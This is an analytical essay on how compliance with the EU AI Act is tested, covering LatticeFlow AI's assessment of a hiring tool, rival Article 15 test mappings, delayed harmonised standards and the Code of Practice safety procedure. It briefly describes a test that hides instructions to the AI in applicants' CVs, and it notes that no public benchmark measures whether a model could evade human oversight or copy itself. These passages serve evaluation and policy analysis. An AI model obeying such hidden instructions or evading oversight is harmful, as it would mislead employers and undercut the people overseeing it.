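The hardest limit to remove is that developers hold information outside testers need. The training summaries the Act requires should help with copyright, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that they help only a little so far. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but not which version, and summaries that cover several models make it hard to tell which data went into which model. A tester still could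 not build a proper copyright benchmark from these summaries.

Guldimann and colleagues anticipate most of these objections. They say they chose breadth over depth, with few benchmarks per requirement, and that their suite inherits the faults of the tests it borrows. They add that developers might be able to use private information to demonstrate better compliance. They reply that a flawed first translation of the law shows regulators and researchers where better tests are needed. This is a fair defence of the paper, though a poor one of calling a low score a compliance gap. The paper's most useful result may be that it identifies requirements with no benchmarks, such as explainability.

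### From models to whole systems: PastaHR

Tests can match the law more closely when the tester knows what the system is for. PastaHR, a recruitment software company, sells JobFit, a tool that assesses how well applications match a job. PastaHR says its AI supports recruiters and does not make hiring decisions. JobFit is probably still high-risk, since the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview. PastaHR had the tool assessed before the high-risk duties apply.

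The only detailed public account comes from the assessor, LatticeFlow AI. *Control AI Risk under the EU AI Act* describes tests of JobFit's accuracy, robustness to changes in language and input, and resistance to manipulation, all based on Article 15. The company has separately published a set of tests for candidate-screening tools, *EU AI Act / Article 15*, in its AI Atlas registry. The set does not name PastaHR, but it covers the same article and kind of product, so it gives a good idea of what such an assessment involves.

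The accuracy test checks one job requirement at a time, such as five years of experience running a kitchen. The system reads the application and decides whether the candidate meets the requirement, and the tester compares its answer with a human's. LatticeFlow AI's *Candidate Screening Accuracy* counts errors that hurt the candidate separately from errors that favour the candidate and hurt the employer. It also explains that small error rates matter because one wrong answer on a mandatory requirement can end an application. If a tool wrongly fails qualified people on 5% of requirements, and its errors are independent, someone who meets all ten requirements for a job has about a 60% chance of getting through.

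For robustness, the tester adds typos to a CV and checks that the outcome stays the same. For cybersecurity, the tester hides instructions to the AI in an applicant's documents. For bias, the tester changes only the applicant's age, gender or national origin. These tests are much closer to what Article 15 is about than tests that use film reviews and world records, because the input is a CV and the person a mistake could harm is known.

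LatticeFlow AI's *Candidate Screening Bias* describes a score of 0.8 as "broadly fair". At that score, one in five altered CVs got a different result although the qualifications were identical. A rejected applicant or an employment court might not consider that fair. The published set also has no test for two of its eight controls. One requires the provider to declare its accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, which an assessor can check by reading them. The other covers biased feedback loops, where a system's skewed output influences its later input. These loops are a serious risk in hiring if a tool learns from the choices of recruiters who have seen its rankings.

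LatticeFlow AI says PastaHR validated that JobFit "meets EU AI Act requirements for high-risk AI systems". The company gives no scores in its account and refers readers to a separate report. It says such tests reveal failure modes but doesn't name any found in JobFit. The claim is wider than the assessment, which covered Article 15 but not the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality or human oversight. PastaHR's website goes further and advertises "full compliance" with the Act.

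## Standards, the Code of Practice and who decides what counts as a test

LatticeFlow AI chose the tests for JobFit, ran them and announced that the tool met the Act's requirements. Another assessor could have read the same article of the Act, chosen different tests and failed the same product. Bielik's argument therefore needs shared standards. Without them, a customer comparing two assessments can't tell whether the systems differ or only the tests do. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* notes that LatticeFlow AI has no legal standing to interpret the Act. Neither do the other organisations that have published their own mappings.

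### Three readings of Article 15

LatticeFlow AI launched AI Atlas, its public registry, on 30 April 2026 with Article 15 among its first entries. Tsankov said in the announcement that existing frameworks "provide no guidance on how to evaluate them". By July the registry covered more than 40 frameworks, according to LatticeFlow AI (2026). The tests depend on how a system is used, so a chatbot that gives financial advice is tested differently from a hiring tool. Anyone can read the mappings, but the tests run on the company's own platform, according to LatticeFlow AI's *A Continuously Updated Public AI Framework Registry*.

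In December 2025, researchers at public institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden published a rival mapping, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025). It divides the high-risk rules into eleven requirements and gives checks for each. It labels every check as either a test of the system or a "control", meaning a review of processes, safeguards or documents. For Article 15, it gives five tests and two controls, which are meant for any kind of AI system. The table compares them with the AI Atlas tests for hiring tools.

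| Subject | AI Atlas, for hiring tools | Buscemi and colleagues, for any system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the tool's answers with a human's, one job requirement at a time | Check that confidence scores match actual performance |
| Robustness | Add typos to a CV and see whether the outcome changes | Check for stress tests, deliberately triggered faults and monitoring of changes in the data |
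| Attacks | Hide instructions to the AI in an applicant's documents | Check that someone has tried to attack the system |
| Breakdowns | Tests on CVs cannot cover this | Check for backup components and a way to hand control to a human |
| Bias | Change only the applicant's age, gender or national origin | Covered under other articles |

The two mappings can give different verdicts on the same hiring tool. One hypothetical tool reads CVs accurately and ignores typos and hidden instructions, but it runs on one server, has no fallback and gives confidence scores that mean little. It would do well on the AI Atlas tests and fail three of the seven checks in the other mapping. A second hypothetical tool has backup servers, a human fallback, meaningful confidence scores and a full record of stress tests and attacks, but it rejects more applicants when their CVs say they are women. It could pass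 all seven checks and fail the AI Atlas bias test. Buscemi and colleagues would look for the bias under a separate requirement, but an assessment limited to Article 15, like PastaHR's, would miss it.

Neither mapping is simply wrong. Buscemi and colleagues say theirs is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and allow for other interpretations. They are applying it to software that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles, so testing with typos in a CV would be irrelevant. Tailoring makes AI Atlas's tests more relevant, but it also makes results harder to compare across products.

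Several of the "tests" in the Luxembourg and Swedish mapping are also less demanding than the name implies. One is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", which an assessor can do by reading the provider's reports. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* relies on paperwork more openly. It includes yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and completed robustness test reports, and a provider could answer yes even if the reported results were terrible.

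Buscemi and colleagues list 66 checks across all eleven requirements. Only 13 are tests, and five of those belong to Article 15, which Bielik's approach suits unusually well. For most of the other high-risk duties, researchers with no assessment platform to sell mainly propose reviews of processes and records.

### One harmonised standard so far

Official standards are supposed to settle such differences. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By 21 October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

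That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a company organises and documents its development work, which is the subject of Article 17. A provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity for those procedures, but not for the product's robustness. The first official standard therefore covers the kind of evidence that Bielik considers insufficient.

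The standards closest to his concerns are drafts. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists one on accuracy and robustness, whose comment round closed on 6 January 2026, and describes its contents as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general rules for every sector. The draft on cybersecurity was open for public comment until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions, according to its abstract on StandICT.eu. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. The draft on risk management went to the Commission in December 2025, before its public comment period, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026).

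If standards are late, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself as a fallback. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using them, firmer deadlines for standards, and wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. If it becomes law, work from outside CEN and CENELEC could gain legal weight under certain conditions, though COMPL-AI and AI Atlas wouldn't automatically benefit.

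### Why a test of AI is hard to standardise

A test standard has to let independent laboratories get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why AI makes this difficult. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and settings that remove this variation often don't match how companies run the model in practice. Many providers depend on data that others collected and documented badly. Frequent model updates add to the problem.

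Suppose a standard requires a system to give consistent answers on 90% of items, and the system's true rate is 92%. With 100 randomly chosen items, it would fail about one time in six by chance. Two laboratories with separate samples would disagree more than a quarter of the time, even if both ran the test correctly. With 1,000 items, they would disagree only about 2% of the time. A standard that names a test and a pass mark but no sample size would therefore leave much of the original problem in place.

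Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as stable measurements rather than identical outputs. Laboratories would report how much their results vary, and providers would supply the software environment so that others could rerun the tests.

A tolerable error rate depends on the system's purpose, so Bisconti and Galisai want two layers of standards. General standards would describe types of test and the evidence a provider must keep, while standards for each sector would set the limits. This is probably the most realistic way to make assessments comparable, because assessors could use the same method to test calibration in a hospital tool and a hiring tool, even if the pass marks differed. But even with a finished general standard on robustness, an assessor may not be able to determine whether a hiring tool has passed.

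### What companies say about time, cost and influence

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They concluded that companies needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice but would get about six. Lawmakers have since postponed the first high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, just under 12 months from now. Even with the delay, companies will have less than 12 months to apply any standard published from now on.

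Another complaint is the cost of the standards. Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 in preparation, at a typical price of €100 to €300 each. A company that bought them all would pay roughly €3,500 to €10,500 before doing any work to comply. DIN sells the draft cybersecurity standard from €149.80. These sums are trivial for large companies, and small ones would probably spend more on the staff who read and apply the documents. The European Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have free access to them. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright.

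Influence over the content matters more in deciding who defines a test. Kilian and colleagues say that large companies dominate the committees and that big American technology and consulting firms often supply most of the participants. Small companies can rarely spare the staff. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national standards bodies vote on the drafts, while 17 partner and liaison organisations, including the trade union confederation, can send comments. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

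Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and Ebel works there. Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. So all three have reasons to want standards that start-ups can afford and testing companies can apply. Their complaint about influence is still plausible, because committee work takes time and large firms can send more people.

One idea in the paper, standards that software can read and execute, is very close to Bielik's programme. Most standards today are PDF files that people must read and interpret, but DIN and its partner organisation DKE are working on executable versions. If a standard came with a test that computers could run, two assessors would have far less room to interpret it differently. The committee that wrote the test would then have made most of the choices, so its membership would matter even more.

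### The Code's safety chapter as a procedure

There are no draft standards for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, and it refers providers to the Code of Practice instead. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out a procedure that providers repeat throughout a model's life.

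| Step | What the provider does | Where model evaluations come in |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the systemic risks, including four the Code names: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Earlier results can reveal new risks |
| Analyse | Estimates how likely and how severe each risk is | The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations here |
| Decide | Compares the risk with limits the provider has defined | The results inform the decision |
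| Mitigate | Adds safeguards and protects the model from theft | Evaluations check whether the safeguards work |
| Monitor | Watches the model after release | New risks require new evaluations |
| Report | Sends the AI Office a report on the model and tells it about serious incidents | The report includes the results |

The Code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its examples of methods include benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. But it doesn't prescribe a benchmark, a sample size or a pass mark. The provider defines the levels of risk it will accept and must justify them to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore follow the Code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

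Public benchmarks are a poor way to fill this gap. *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 study that Bisconti and Galisai co-wrote, compared about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code tells providers to consider. Most of the relevant questions concerned ordinary unreliability, such as made-up facts. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The study covered popular public benchmarks, so developers and government institutes may have better tests, but outsiders can't easily rerun any that are kept private.

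LatticeFlow AI's unsigned guide, *The EU Code of Practice Explained*, sorts the chapter's ten commitments into four groups: the overall framework, the cycle of assessment and mitigation, the resulting documents, and the two commitments on security and organisation. This helpful simplification also shows how much of the chapter lies outside testing, since only four of the ten commitments belong to the cycle.

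The duties for new general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, weeks after the Code appeared. The guide mentions this date elsewhere, but it misleadingly describes the Code as a way to behave responsibly "before the EU AI Act becomes legally binding" and gives August 2026 as the expected date of full enforcement. A provider who didn't sign the Code had the same legal duties and needed another way to show compliance.

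### The dispute over pausing the Act

In the summer of 2025 a group of European companies asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. Their open letter, "Stop the Clock", came from the EU AI Champions Initiative and covered both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. General Catalyst leads the initiative, whose partners include Airbus, Siemens and Mistral. LatticeFlow AI had joined earlier that year, when Tsankov promised in a statement published by the company to argue for "lean, actionable regulatory rules".

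Tsankov disagreed with part of the letter. He wanted a short pause in the rules for general-purpose models because "systemic risk" lacked a clear scientific basis and the Code had not yet appeared. But he wanted the EU to keep the rules for high-risk systems on schedule. These were "a different case", he wrote, because their harms were well understood and banks, insurers and health-care providers were already managing them.

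The EU did the reverse, applying the duties for general-purpose models on time and later postponing the high-risk ones. One of lawmakers' stated reasons was the lack of standards, which counts against Tsankov's claim that the high-risk part of the Act was ready. People can understand the harm that a hiring tool can do without having an agreed way to measure it. Tsankov said much the same at the launch of AI Atlas, when he complained that frameworks gave no guidance on evaluation.

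Tsankov also based his case for pressing ahead on COMPL-AI, which he presented as a way to check AI before companies use it in high-risk systems. But COMPL-AI tests language models and has no pass mark, so it could not replace the missing standards. His better argument is that delay hurts companies that want clear rules. Companies that invested in meeting the August 2026 date now have to wait, while competitors that did nothing have gained time.

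Bielik's doubts about general-purpose models were reasonable when he wrote. The Code of Practice has since removed one of them, though it leaves the choice of tests largely to providers. Waiting for the science to settle would also have left providers of the most capable models without these duties while the models' abilities grew quickly.

### The Scientific Panel and the US executive order

The EU activated a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, and the US government issued an executive order on advanced AI models a day later. That month, LatticeFlow AI said in *The US and EU Agree* that both had come to share its view that such models "require independent evaluation".

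The company's own account contradicts the American half of this claim, because it describes the US scheme as voluntary. Developers can give the government a model for a security review before release, but they are not required to. The order does show that the government considers outside testing useful, which is a much weaker point.

The European half is stronger but still overstated. The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, can request information from providers and can formally warn the office about a particular model. None of this obliges a provider to pass an independent test before release. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to evaluate its own model using "standardised protocols", which no official standard yet supplies. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate models but does not require it to evaluate every one.

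The best support for LatticeFlow AI's claim is in the Code, which the company's article doesn't discuss. The Code is voluntary, but providers who sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with some exceptions. For instance, a provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

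The new bodies have only begun their work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, and that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A company that answers such questions gives its own account of what happened, and officials would need access to the models and an agreed method of testing to check it.
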